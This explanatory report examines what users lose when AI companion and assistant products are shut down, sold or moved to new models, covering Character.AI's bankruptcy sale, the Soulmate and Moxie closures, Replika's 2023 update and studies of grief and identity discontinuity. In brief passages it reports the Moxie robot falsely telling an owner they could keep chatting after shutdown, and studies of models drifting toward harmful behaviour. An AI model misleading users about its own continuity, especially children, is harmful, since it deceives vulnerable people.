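# What happens to users and safeguards when an AI product is shut down, sold or moved to another model

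## What can change when an AI product is shut down, sold or moved to another model?

AI companions, assistants and agents are services that let people talk to a language model, or give it work, through a company's app or website. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers an AI character as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions and helps with tasks, while an agent carries out tasks itself, such as sending email or writing code. The categories overlap because many people treat a general assistant as a companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of around 3.5 million daily visitors for Character.AI in 2024 and more than 30 million registered users for Replika.

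The company that runs an AI product can shut it down, sell it or switch it to a different model while people are using it, and users rarely have a say. Such a change is a disruption when it alters or ends existing users' relationship with the product. An AI product has parts that can change separately, including some that most users never see, and what users lose depends on which parts are affected.

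### The layers of an AI product

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find where a model ends and the product around it begins. They define an AI model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to calculate an output from them. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects them to any other components. They classify doubtful elements by asking whether each is a component made of trained parameters. A system prompt (the standing instructions a provider puts before a conversation) and a database of past conversations are not, so both belong to the system. Filters that screen messages can fit either category, since some are lists of rules and others are small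 trained models.

To follow what happens to users, it helps to divide the system into six layers: the app, the persona, the stored history and memory, the safety filters, the underlying model, and the company that makes the promises. When a user types a message into the app, software combines it with some of the stored history and the persona (the name, character description and instructions that tell the model whom to play). A filter may check this input before the underlying model calculates a reply. Another filter may check the reply, and the app then displays it and saves the exchange. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so a companion's apparent memory of a user is mostly stored text, which a provider can in principle give to a different model.

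Users' conversations can end up in both the model and the wider system. Sun and colleagues count training data as part of the model, because it shapes the parameters, and data that the product looks up during use as part of the wider system. If a company has trained a model on its users' chats, deleting the stored chats does not change the parameters, and whoever acquires the model also gets the effects of that training.

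Safeguards, meaning any measures that protect users, also belong to several layers of a product. Training can make a model less likely to produce harmful replies, and filters can stop some of the rest, while age checks, human review and privacy promises depend on the company and its staff. Sun and colleagues point out that a model can pass rigorous safety assessments and still behave differently once a developer adds other components. They describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material and placed the fault with the system, not the underlying model.

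Different firms often own different layers of one product. Character.AI began by training its own models, but in August 2024 it announced that it would make greater use of other firms' models alongside them (quoted in Willison, 2024). A company that rents a model usually reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send inputs to the model and receive replies. The app's company can then keep the persona and the history while the supplier keeps the model.

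### Which layers survive which event

The table gives the usual outcome of six kinds of event. A contract or a provider's own choices can alter any entry.

| Event | App | Persona | History and memory | Underlying model | Safety filters | Company behind the promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Ends | Lost unless users can copy it | Lost to users unless they can export it | Out of reach, though it may still run in other products | End with the service | May continue or dissolve |
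| Asset sale | Moves if the buyer takes it | Usually moves with the app | Moves if the terms of sale allow | Moves if the seller owns it and the buyer takes it | Can move as software; the buyer decides whether to use them | Changes |
| Purchase of the whole company | Stays at first | Stays at first | Stays with the company | Stays at first | Stay at first | Usually the same company under a new owner |
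| Licence of technology and hiring of staff | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays, and another firm may use it too | Stay, perhaps with fewer people to maintain them | Same company, fewer staff |
| Model replacement | Stays | Text stays, replies may differ | Can carry over | Changes | The app's filters can stay; behaviour from training changes | Same company |
| Cut-off by an upstream supplier | Stays, but cannot reply without another model | Text stays | Stays with the app's company | Lost | The app's own filters stay; the supplier's go | Same company |

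In an asset sale, the buyer chooses which parts of a company to take and need not take on all its duties, so parts of a single product can go to different owners. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and is seeking a court-approved sale of its assets under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, lists AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations among the assets on offer. The company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that one bidder won the brand, website, apps and models, and that Disney won a non-exclusive licence to certain intellectual property. The platform deal covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's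 *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and awaits a court hearing in December.

When an AI product's assets are sold, earlier promises do not automatically bind the buyer. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft contract for the Character.AI sale offered the assets "as is" and contained none of the nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set. The draft predates the auction, so it is evidence of the starting terms of such a sale, not of the terms the buyer finally accepted.

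When a buyer acquires the whole company, the business that made the promises normally continues under a new owner. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this reasoning when Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp. The head of its consumer protection bureau reminded both firms that privacy promises to customers do not change. A 2015 FTC statement, quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lets companies either keep the earlier promise or get consumers' permission first. That position covers personal data and does not require a new owner to keep the app open or the model unchanged.

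A company can also lose much of its expertise without changing owners. In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's language model technology and hired its two co-founders and some of its research team, according to Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO*. The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reports that most of the staff stayed to work on the product. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using its own technology, and users kept the same app and characters. The company turned towards outside models at the same time.

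In a model replacement, the company and the app stay the same but the underlying model changes. This often follows a retirement, when the provider withdraws an older model from use. Deprecation is the advance notice of a retirement. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users in *What to expect when models change* that their earlier conversations can carry over to newer models, although "tone or style may change". A provider can also force an app's operator to switch models by cutting off its API access, as happened to the character-chat service Janitor AI.

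### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

Do and colleagues collected 30 disruptions from February 2023 to May 2026. They began with the Google Play store, where searches for "AI" and "AI companion" produced 152 apps that people could use for companionship, and kept the 79 with at least a million downloads. They then searched Google and Google News for each app's name alongside words such as "update", "retire", "ban" and "restrict", going back to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Closed apps disappear from the store, so they also searched for phrases such as "AI companion" and "AI therapy" paired with "shut down".

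An event had to meet four conditions. The platform, not the user, had to have started it, and it had to affect people who already had a relationship with the AI. An official notice or news report had to document it, and there had to be a record of users reacting badly. The researchers waived the last condition where a service closed or users lost all access to their companion, because they considered the loss unambiguous in those cases. Sixteen of the 19 platforms were dedicated companion systems, including three mental-health or therapy chatbots and one robot. The other three were general assistants: ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi.

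Do and colleagues then sorted the events by what changed for the user. They counted an event as a withdrawal if users lost the character or model they talked to. Their first categories, based on whether a service still operated, had not covered the removal of one character or model from a platform that stayed open. Withdrawal was the most common type, with 11 events, eight of which closed a whole service, such as the companion app Soulmate. Seven events restricted how much interaction users could have or keep, as when the app Chai limited visible chat history to 14 days. Five narrowed the scope of conversation, as when ChatGPT began to route sensitive exchanges to different models. Four changed the model behind a persona that remained available, as with Character.AI's PipSqueak 2. Two closed an access channel, such as SpicyChat's iPhone app, and one removed a feature, Replika's erotic role-play.

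Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the events, commercial or organisational circumstances for 11 and technical development for five. These add up to 31 because one withdrawal had both a safety and a commercial reason. The "safety or regulation" category covers companies' own judgement, pressure from regulators, copyright claims, app-store policies and the supplier's terms that led to Janitor AI's cut-off. It includes all five restrictions on the scope of conversation. Limits on the amount of interaction were mostly commercial (five of seven), and model changes were mostly technical (three of four). The researchers took the reasons from company announcements and news coverage, so motives that companies kept private would not appear.

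The counts are a poor guide to how often each type of event occurs. The collection includes a model update only if people protested against it, but a closure could be included without any protest. OpenAI alone describes regular model updates, so the four model changes recorded across 19 platforms in three years must be far fewer than actually occurred. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may over-represent events that caused visible controversy. The search probably also over-represents closures among small services. The search for shutdowns could find an app with fewer than a million downloads, but a new message limit in the same app was unlikely to be noticed. Sales are not a separate type, because a change of owner counts only once it changes something for users.

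### A service that stays online and a relationship that can continue

Do and colleagues distinguish technical continuity, whether the service remains accessible, from relational continuity, whether users can keep interacting with an established companion through the features that sustain the relationship. A service can lose relational continuity while remaining accessible. All five restrictions on the scope of conversation left the service online, but each removed a form of interaction, such as romantic role-play, that some relationships depended on. By contrast, when SpicyChat's iPhone app stopped working, users lost a convenient way to reach their companion but could still reach the same one on the web.

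The researchers use the term "relational discontinuity" for the removal or serious restriction of something a user relied on to keep up the relationship. It is one of four risk factors they use when they measure distress. They wanted a provider to be able to judge it before making a change, so they looked at which features disappear and did not consider users' reactions. By that rule, 22 of the 30 events were discontinuous, including every withdrawal. Three of the four model changes were not, because the companion and its features remained available, even if the companion wrote differently afterwards.

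*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people often speak of an AI companion as distinct from the model or platform and able to move between services. One user wrote: "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) moved companions out of ChatGPT by copying memory logs and custom instructions into rival products. One reported that the companion said the same things as before, "maybe a little less poetic". Some doubted that a companion's identity would survive the move.

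*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes successes and failures in users' attempts to move AI companions to other services or models. The study analysed 89 posts and 3,430 comments and replies on the Chinese platform RedNote, from a period in 2026 when several providers were restricting or closing companion functions. One user found that a transferred companion could still draw on details of earlier conversations. Another user's companion began to mention events that had never happened between them. The same persona could sound unfamiliar on a different model. The relationship also changed when a transfer kept the persona and history but the companion no longer sent messages unprompted. Yuan and colleagues conclude that persona, manner of relating and infrastructure are "not independent layers". Companies can sell, delete or replace each layer separately,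 but users recognise a companion only when several layers work together. The evidence consists of users' own judgements in public posts, so it cannot show how often transfers succeed.

Even after a successful transfer, the user still depends on someone else. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines teenagers' relationships with AI companions, in which the company controls access, memory, model behaviour and data storage. Moving to another service gives that control to another company. A RedNote user warned that a home-made companion running on a rented API could still stop working if the supplier withdrew access. Users can avoid that risk by running a model on their own machine, but this takes equipment and technical skill. When one person on RedNote recommended it, another replied that they did not have a computer.

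## What do users go through when a companion closes for good?

When a whole service closes, users can keep a companion only by rebuilding it somewhere else, usually before the company's deadline. Researchers have studied two such closures in some detail: Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in September 2023, and Moxie, a talking robot for children whose maker failed in December 2024. Both closures caused intense grief in some users. A larger study of Reddit posts, covering many kinds of ending, helps explain why other people were only annoyed and some felt better for leaving.

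### Soulmate

Soulmate let people talk to an AI character by text or voice call. It had only a few thousand active users by the end, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*, which draws on interviews by the news site Insider. Many of them had left Replika earlier that year after it removed erotic role-play, so the closure was their second disruption in a few months. In September they learned that Soulmate's owner had been through a sale, that the app was closing for what appeared to be business reasons, and that they had about a week left.

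That week, some users posted memorials on Reddit or commissioned portraits of their companions. One woman, who cried all night at the news, set up a support group on Zoom. She asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate it in another app, and it said no. The day before the closure, she held a farewell ritual she had devised. A married man questioned his companion, Sam, and used the answers to build a copy in Kindroid, another companion app. Kindroid asks users to write a backstory for each character. In his, a hurricane had destroyed the developers' offices and he had searched for Sam until he found "her" inside Kindroid. He felt the copy had "picked up where we left off".

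The short notice also gave Jaime Banks, who studies human communication with machines at Syracuse University, time to study users' reactions. After seeing users discuss the closure online, she obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours and posted a request for participants on the forum, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Fifty-eight users gave open-ended answers around the time of the shutdown. According to a summary by Do and colleagues, most experienced the loss as both an emotional and a technological event. They often called it a death, some metaphorically and some literally, and many tried to recreate the companion on another platform.

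Users' responses depended on what they thought the companion was. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, reports that Banks's participants spoke of deletion, departure and death, and saw the companion as a person, an idea, data, a platform or merely a function. Those who felt the persona could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others felt it belonged to the Soulmate app and could not exist outside it, so they mourned its death as permanent.

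These users knew the chatbot was not human. Banks summed up their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Many told her that they had subscribed after a loss or a period of isolation, or that they were introverted or autistic, and that they found the companion a more satisfying friend than people they had met. Syracuse University reports that a few were simply disappointed by the closure while others were deeply distraught, and that many turned to forums for support from people in the same position. Banks worries that those who grieve deeply will get no help if the people around them do not accept that they have lost anything.

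### Moxie

In 2020 the American company Embodied launched Moxie, a 15-inch robot with an animated face, for children aged 5 to 10. It cost $799 and was meant to help them practise social skills such as taking turns and making eye contact. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* describes it as a product specifically for autistic children. In December 2024 Embodied announced that a lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. Its *Closing FAQs* warned owners that the robot would probably stop working "within days".

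The Moxie robot stood in the family's home, but the language model that produced its conversation ran on remote servers. Moxie used speech recognition to follow what a child said and face recognition to judge the child's emotions. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains that each reply takes computing power that somebody has to pay for. When the payments stop, the robot can no longer hold a conversation, even if its hardware still works. Embodied told owners that no interactive or learning function would work offline and that the parents' app would close too.

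Embodied said it could not offer refunds, but would try to prioritize purchases from the previous 30 days if it found a buyer for the company or its assets. Parents who had bought the robot on credit had to contact the lender about the remaining payments. Warranties and repairs ended, and no staff would be available to answer questions. To help parents tell their children, the company supplied a letter from the "Global Robotics Lab" that it described as age-appropriate.

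Videos of crying children soon spread on social media. In one clip, an adult owner asked Moxie whether it should stay on her shelf after the shutdown. The robot replied that this would be nice because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together". This was false, but a young child could easily have believed it. Some parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees to keep the service going, and others suggested that Embodied publish its technology for anyone to use.

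Embodied had told owners that Moxie's cloud services could not be replicated locally. Soon afterwards, in a statement that OSnews reproduced, it announced that former members of its technical team were working on a way to do this. Their program, OpenMoxie, runs on a computer in the owner's home and replaces Embodied's servers. Owners first had to install a final update on the robot while the old servers were still running. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* gave 30 January 2025 as the latest shutdown date. *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, a thread on an owners' forum, advised people to watch the update install because no message would confirm it afterwards.

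OpenMoxie let families keep the robot working, but only if they heard about it in time and could set up a server. Embodied released it "as is", without support, and directed people with questions to a Reddit group. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) dismiss it as damage control in *I don't Want You to Die*. That is harsh on a company that had run out of money, but Embodied would have reached many more families if it had built and tested a local mode while it still had staff.

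*Rip Moxie* (2026), a case study of the shutdown based on the company's public statements and users' reactions online, concludes that companies carefully design the start of a child's relationship with a robot but give far less thought to the end. Moxie had no planned ending, so parents had to comfort their children, explain what was happening and deal with the technology themselves. The study included no interviews with families, so it doesn't show how many children were upset or for how long.

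Yang and colleagues instead asked who the public thought was responsible. They recruited 72 American adults through Prolific, a website for research participants, and showed them a four-minute video made from four clips of distressed children. The participants then answered open-ended questions about who was to blame and whether somebody should have to keep such a service running after the company closes. They blamed the company most often, for its finances and for making a robot that depended on its servers. They also held developers, marketers, parents and government responsible.

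Participants were almost evenly divided on whether the robot's service should have to continue, and many were unsure. Supporters proposed a final software update to preserve basic functions, a monthly fee or a government rescue. Opponents asked who would pay for a bankrupt company's servers, and some thought children would be better off without the robot. Democrats tended to blame the company and Republicans the parents, but these groups are small because the whole sample was only 72 people. The participants were not from affected families and had just watched children cry, so their answers are evidence about public attitudes to blame, not about how much harm the shutdown did.

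Yang and colleagues also cite a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot. The children outgrew the robot's purpose, but 18 of the families kept it and went on charging and displaying it at home. Unlike users whose companion is shut down, those families could let the relationship fade at their own pace because they still had the robot.

### Why people react so differently

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues looked for what separates users who grieve from those who move on. In January 2026 they collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI companions, and kept 307,717 after removing deleted and empty ones. Two of them independently labelled the same 500 random posts and agreed that 50 were about the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI. Their definition covers closures, updates and new restrictions, as well as lost devices and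 users' own decisions to leave.

They then used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to search the whole collection, and it flagged 86,551 posts. The paper's introduction therefore gives a figure of over 80,000 posts about endings, which is probably much too high. In the 500-post test, 27 of the 68 posts that the model flagged were off topic, and applying the 10% rate that the researchers found by hand to the whole collection gives about 31,000 posts. The findings come from around 800 posts that the researchers analysed by hand. They read these in rounds, looked for exceptions, and stopped when two rounds in a row produced nothing new. This method is good for identifying kinds of reaction, but it does not measure how common each one is.

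People tended to react more strongly when the companion seemed more human to them. Users who gave it its own name, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner or relative tended to write about heartbreak. Those who treated it as a tool complained about the service, with comments such as "that is annoying to me". They rarely spoke of a permanent loss, perhaps because one tool can replace another.

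Users who believed a change was final were more likely to look back on the relationship, accept that it was over and turn to other companions or activities. Those who thought they could undo it often got stuck trying to repair the companion again and again. One person kept loading archived conversations into a new version, knowing that it would fail again: "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Calling the change a "death" did not reliably mean that a user thought it was final, because some people who used the word later described a successful reincarnation.

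Users' reactions also depended on whom they held responsible. Those who blamed the company usually believed that the real companion was still there, "trapped behind the Safety Layer" in one person's words. They looked for ways around the restriction and saw a measure meant to protect them as an obstacle to rescuing the companion. Users who thought the companion itself had changed, or had chosen to leave, seldom tried to reverse what had happened. A small minority saw the companion and the underlying model as the same thing, so they considered a new model a different being even if it had all the old memories.

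People who ended the relationship themselves appeared to find closure more easily, although fewer posts came from them. One user set strict rules against sending a last message or looking for a replacement character, and stressed not going through it alone. Another had come out as transgender with a companion's encouragement, then left to live more fully offline. That user was grateful to the companion and found the parting painful, but did not ask anyone to bring it back.

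### Ambiguous loss

Poonsiriwong and colleagues explain the cycles of repair with Pauline Boss's idea of ambiguous loss. A loss is ambiguous when a person cannot tell whether someone is really gone. Relatives of a missing person face this, as do people whose parent has severe dementia and is physically present but no longer seems like the same person. They find it hard to mourn because mourning would mean accepting an end that nothing has confirmed. A companion can cause similar uncertainty if the app still opens and shows the old conversations, but the replies no longer sound right.

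Even a complete shutdown may not have a clear end date. Soulmate's users had a last day to log in, but Moxie's owners at first had no such date, because Embodied could not say when the service would stop and was looking for another company to take it over. OpenMoxie then gave them another reason to hope. Families were preparing to say goodbye to a robot that might come back, and parents had to explain this to young children.

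A second idea in the study is disenfranchised grief, which is grief that other people do not regard as legitimate. Someone who has lost a chatbot may be ridiculed instead of receiving the sympathy, and perhaps time off work, that they could expect after losing a human partner. Banks worried about this, and it helps explain why so many users turned to forums where others had the same experience.

### How typical are the people who grieve?

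Nearly all of these accounts come from people who chose to give them. If Soulmate had 3,000 active users, Banks heard from about 2% of them, and she found them through a forum where people were already discussing the closure. Users who weren't upset and simply deleted the app had little reason to reply. Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton University, told Scientific American that surveys of companion users have this problem in general. The selection is even stronger with the Moxie videos, because parents decided what to film and post, and Yang and colleagues then picked clips that showed distress. Such samples can show that severe grief occurs and what forms it takes, but not what share of users experience it.

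The link between finality and acceptance may depend partly on when people choose to post, another limitation of Reddit data that Poonsiriwong and colleagues partly acknowledge. People who ask for help with a companion usually think it can be repaired, while people who write about the past have often come to terms with it. Those who left by choice may also have been more ready to leave, so their calmer endings do not prove that a farewell feature would help someone whose app is about to close.

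*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of emotional dependency and loss among companion users. It rated 13 of them as high in quality but concluded that the research could not establish cause and effect. The reports of anxiety, withdrawal and similar symptoms came largely from researchers' coding of what users wrote online, not from clinical diagnoses. Experiments are rarer, but Do and colleagues cite one in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were more attached. This supports giving notice, although losing a staged interaction is a much smaller loss than losing a companion of several months.

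*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, an article on mental-health applications, suggests that strong distress may be an expected response to the sudden withdrawal of support, and not necessarily a sign of illness. Its most serious warning applies only to rare cases, such as users with a delusional attachment to the AI.

Many users probably have much less at stake. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, described in Scientific American, only 15% used one every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. These figures are an imperfect measure of attachment, however.

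Some people partly benefited from the end of a companion. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found accounts of users who gradually regained control over their use after a disruption, or who began spending more time with other people. One mother quoted by the Daily Dot reacted mildly. She was "thankful" for the year her child had had with Moxie, but wanted Embodied to compensate the families who had only just bought one.

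## Why can a companion seem like someone else after an update?

Users may feel that a different character is answering them after an update because much of what they recognise as a companion's personality comes from the underlying model and from settings they never see. An update often changes one or both, while usually leaving the companion's name, picture and old conversations in place.

### How a model produces a character

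A language model builds a reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text includes the companion's persona, stored memories and recent conversation, and the model's parameters determine what probabilities that text produces. A companion's manner therefore depends on how likely the model makes different replies, and the persona describes that manner only in outline.

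When a provider copies a companion's persona and memories to a new model, it gives that model the same input. But the new model has different parameters, so it assigns different probabilities to the words that could come next. If the persona is described as "warm, teasing and devoted", one model might use nicknames and short jokes, while another might write long, earnest paragraphs. Both fit the description, but someone who has spent a year with the first model will notice the difference.

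An invented example shows how quickly. Suppose the old model uses a pet name for the user in 60% of its replies and the new one in 20%. Ten replies then contain about six pet names with the old model and two with the new one. If each reply is independent of the others, the chance that the old model would produce two or fewer is

0.4¹⁰ + (10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹) + (45 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%. For the new model it is about 68%. One reply without a pet name means little, since the old model left it out 40% of the time, but ten such replies may take only a few minutes of chatting. Users also notice several habits at once, such as the length of messages and how often the companion asks a question.

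Each reply depends partly on earlier ones because models tend to continue patterns in the text they receive. An old conversation full of pet names therefore makes the new model more likely to use them. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the old habits can fade as new replies replace the old ones. As a result, a companion that seemed unchanged on the first evening may seem unfamiliar a week later.

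*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent's continuity by its identity records, memory and code, and leaves out the model. It sets out a procedure for moving all three to a new model or server without accidentally creating a second agent. This definition is sensible for an agent that has to finish its work under the right person's control, but a companion could meet it in full and still sound like a different person after moving to a new model.

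### Changes outside the underlying model

The same model can also produce a different character if the provider changes the filters or instructions around it. A filter may replace an affectionate reply with a stock refusal. A new line in the hidden instructions, such as a request to keep answers brief, affects every persona on the service. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that system-level instructions kept an agent's persona stable. Once those instructions were gone, the conversation history sometimes sustained the persona and sometimes undermined it, and the conversation could appear to recover even when the persona had not.

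A companion's memory can fail even if nobody deletes anything. Many products convert each stored memory into a list of numbers called a vector, then search for the vectors closest to the user's latest message. Vectors made by different models are generally not comparable, so a provider that changes the model behind this search has to convert the old memories again. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends rebuilding the vector indexes completely and testing the new model on the old memory store. It also advises checking whether information was lost when the system wrote, retrieved or read it, because each fault needs a different repair. Any of these faults may make it seem to the user that the companion has forgotten something important.

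Some services switch models automatically. Character.AI's (c.ai) lite plan, announced in *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026), includes a daily allowance of messages on premium models. When subscribers use it up, the chat switches to the standard model, so a character's manner can change mid-conversation. ChatGPT routes sensitive exchanges to a different model, which can cause a similar change at a worse time, when the user is upset.

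A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also changed that model's manner without changing its name.

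Kaplan's experiments show that a setting can matter as much as an update. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an operator can shorten or disable this to save money. Kaplan trained one such model on medical advice that was partly harmful. Its answers to test questions hardly changed with reasoning on, but with reasoning off they shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice, even though the parameters were the same in both conditions.

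### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) says Replika had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its global annual revenue. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users worldwide.

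Users had no warning. Companions that had responded to sexual messages in kind now answered "let's change the subject", and users did not know why, or how long this would last. Some described heartbreak and sexual rejection. The reaction on Reddit was so strong that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

An order about Italians' data does not explain why adults in other countries lost the feature. Hadero (2024), in *AI girlfriends and boyfriends are making their mark amid artificial intelligence boom*, attributes the change to some users' complaints of unwanted sexual advances from their companions. The order and the complaints may both have played a part.

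On 24 March Replika's parent company, Luka, let only people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version, with erotic role-play restored. In May 2025 the Italian authority announced a €5 million fine against Luka over its legal basis for processing users' data and its lack of effective age checks. The case did not cover how Luka had treated its existing adult users.

Replika users have also reported losing companions to later updates. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) follows one autistic businesswoman through a six-month relationship with Xander, a Replika companion, that ended when a software update corrupted the character.

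### The studies of identity discontinuity

De Freitas and colleagues use "identity discontinuity" for a user's perception that a companion is no longer the one they knew before a change. The idea comes from research on how people judge each other. In one earlier experiment, participants considered a pill that would permanently alter one part of a person's mind. They were most likely to say the person had become someone else if the pill changed morality, followed by personality and then memory. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people treat the traits that shape relationships as essential. This would explain why a companion that remembers everything but turns down affection can seem like an impostor.

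The study began with 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the update, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, there were 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. Posts with phrases from a list of mental-health concerns rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Given the timing, the update almost certainly upset many people on these forums. The mental-health figure is weaker evidence, because it rests on a few dozen posts found by keyword search.

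In April and May 2023 the researchers surveyed 145 Replika users in the United States and Canada who had noticed the change. The more strongly users felt that their Replika was no longer the same, the more mourning they reported (a regression coefficient of 0.67) and the worse the reported effects on their mental health (0.53). These are correlations, and the participants were recalling events from about two months earlier. 88% of them regarded their Replika as a partner, compared with 37% in a later survey on the same kind of forum, so the sample over-represents the people with the most to lose from this update.

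Users commented on much more than sex. One person found their Replika's speech "concise and distant", and another wrote that theirs "seemed to have a higher IQ before the change". Luka may have adjusted its filters several times, so some of these comments could reflect real changes in ordinary conversation. Repeated refusals may also have made users notice flaws that were already there.

Two further surveys measured how much the relationship mattered to users. In one, 101 Replika users rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. In the other, 120 users imagined permanently losing several things and rated how much they would mourn each out of 100. They gave Replika 64, below a pet (75) but above a favourite game character (55), app (54), car (52) or brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed to lose the app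 or car as to lose Replika, which suggests that the mourning ratings measured more than disappointment.

The remaining three studies were experiments with users of various companion apps. Participants read a randomly assigned description of how the company had updated their companion, then rated how they would feel. The table gives average mourning scores out of 100.

| What participants imagined | Participants in the experiment | If nothing changed | If the companion changed |
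|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes cold; user has a free account | 340 | 8 | 45 |
| It becomes cold; user has a lifetime subscription | 340 | 16 | 59 |
| It becomes cold; user cannot go back to the old version | 320 | 8 | 51 |
| It becomes cold; user can go back | 320 | 16 | 39 |
| It understands language and emotional context better | 302 | 14 | 21 |
| It can talk to, and love, many more users at once | 302 | 14 | 40 |

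In the first experiment, the change to a cold manner accounted for about 61% of the variation in mourning scores. The scenario specified that the companion otherwise thought and acted as before, so a change in manner alone was enough to produce this effect. Lifetime subscribers expected to mourn more than free users, by 0.56 standard deviations. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that investment makes people more sensitive to a change, but subscribers also scored higher when nothing had changed, and the test for extra sensitivity fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

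The option to restore the old version reduced mourning by 0.44 standard deviations, although mourning stayed well above the level for an unchanged companion. But people whose companion had not changed mourned slightly more when they had this option. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made them suspect a hidden difference.

In the third experiment, better language skills raised the perceived discontinuity in a companion's identity from 18 to 46, a large effect of 1.18 standard deviations, but raised mourning by only 7 points. People can accept that a companion has changed somewhat if it treats them as well as before. Mourning rose much more when the supposed improvement made the relationship less exclusive.

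These experiments can show cause and effect, but only for imagined updates. The cold scenario explicitly described the companion as having "lost interest in any deep interactions". A real user has to infer such a change from replies that vary from day to day, and can get it wrong. In an article on Character.AI, 404 Media quoted a woman who thought her characters had changed just after some of the best weeks she had ever had with them. Even an unchanged model is likely to seem worse after an unusually good run.

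### PipSqueak 2

On 28 April 2026, Character.AI made PipSqueak 2 the default model for free accounts. The change affected characters that users had been talking to for a long time. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reports that the company moved existing chats to the new model and immediately retired other models, which the app calls "chat styles", including Roar. The company moved Soft Launch and Meow to a "Legacy" menu and planned to retire them around 8 May.

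Character.AI had promised stronger character consistency and better memory, but many users complained that replies described gestures and inner thoughts at length with hardly any speech, and that characters became romantic when the story did not call for it. A feedback thread drew 1,000 comments, almost all negative, according to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*. The character descriptions had not changed, but the new model produced a different mix of speech and narration from them.

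The thread is good evidence of what people disliked, although satisfied users had less reason to comment. It is harder to tell how much of the anger was about the model, because Character.AI had also added advertisements, usage limits, content filters and age checks, and 404 Media describes a revolt against all of these together.

In May the company released a temporary version called PipSqueak 2 Yap, which PiunikaWeb says has more dialogue and lighter narration. It introduced PipSqueak 3 more carefully in September. New chats start on PipSqueak 3, but existing ones keep the style the user has chosen, and PipSqueak 2 remains available in the Legacy menu. Users can therefore avoid an unwanted change in the middle of a relationship for as long as the company keeps the old model running.

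### Can a provider predict the reaction before release?

A list of the features an update removes is not enough to predict whether a companion will seem like someone else. The rule Do and colleagues use for relational discontinuity would have flagged Replika's update in advance, but would not have shown that PipSqueak 2's characters hardly spoke.

A provider can instead give both versions the same messages and compare the results. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, defines drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request:

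D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

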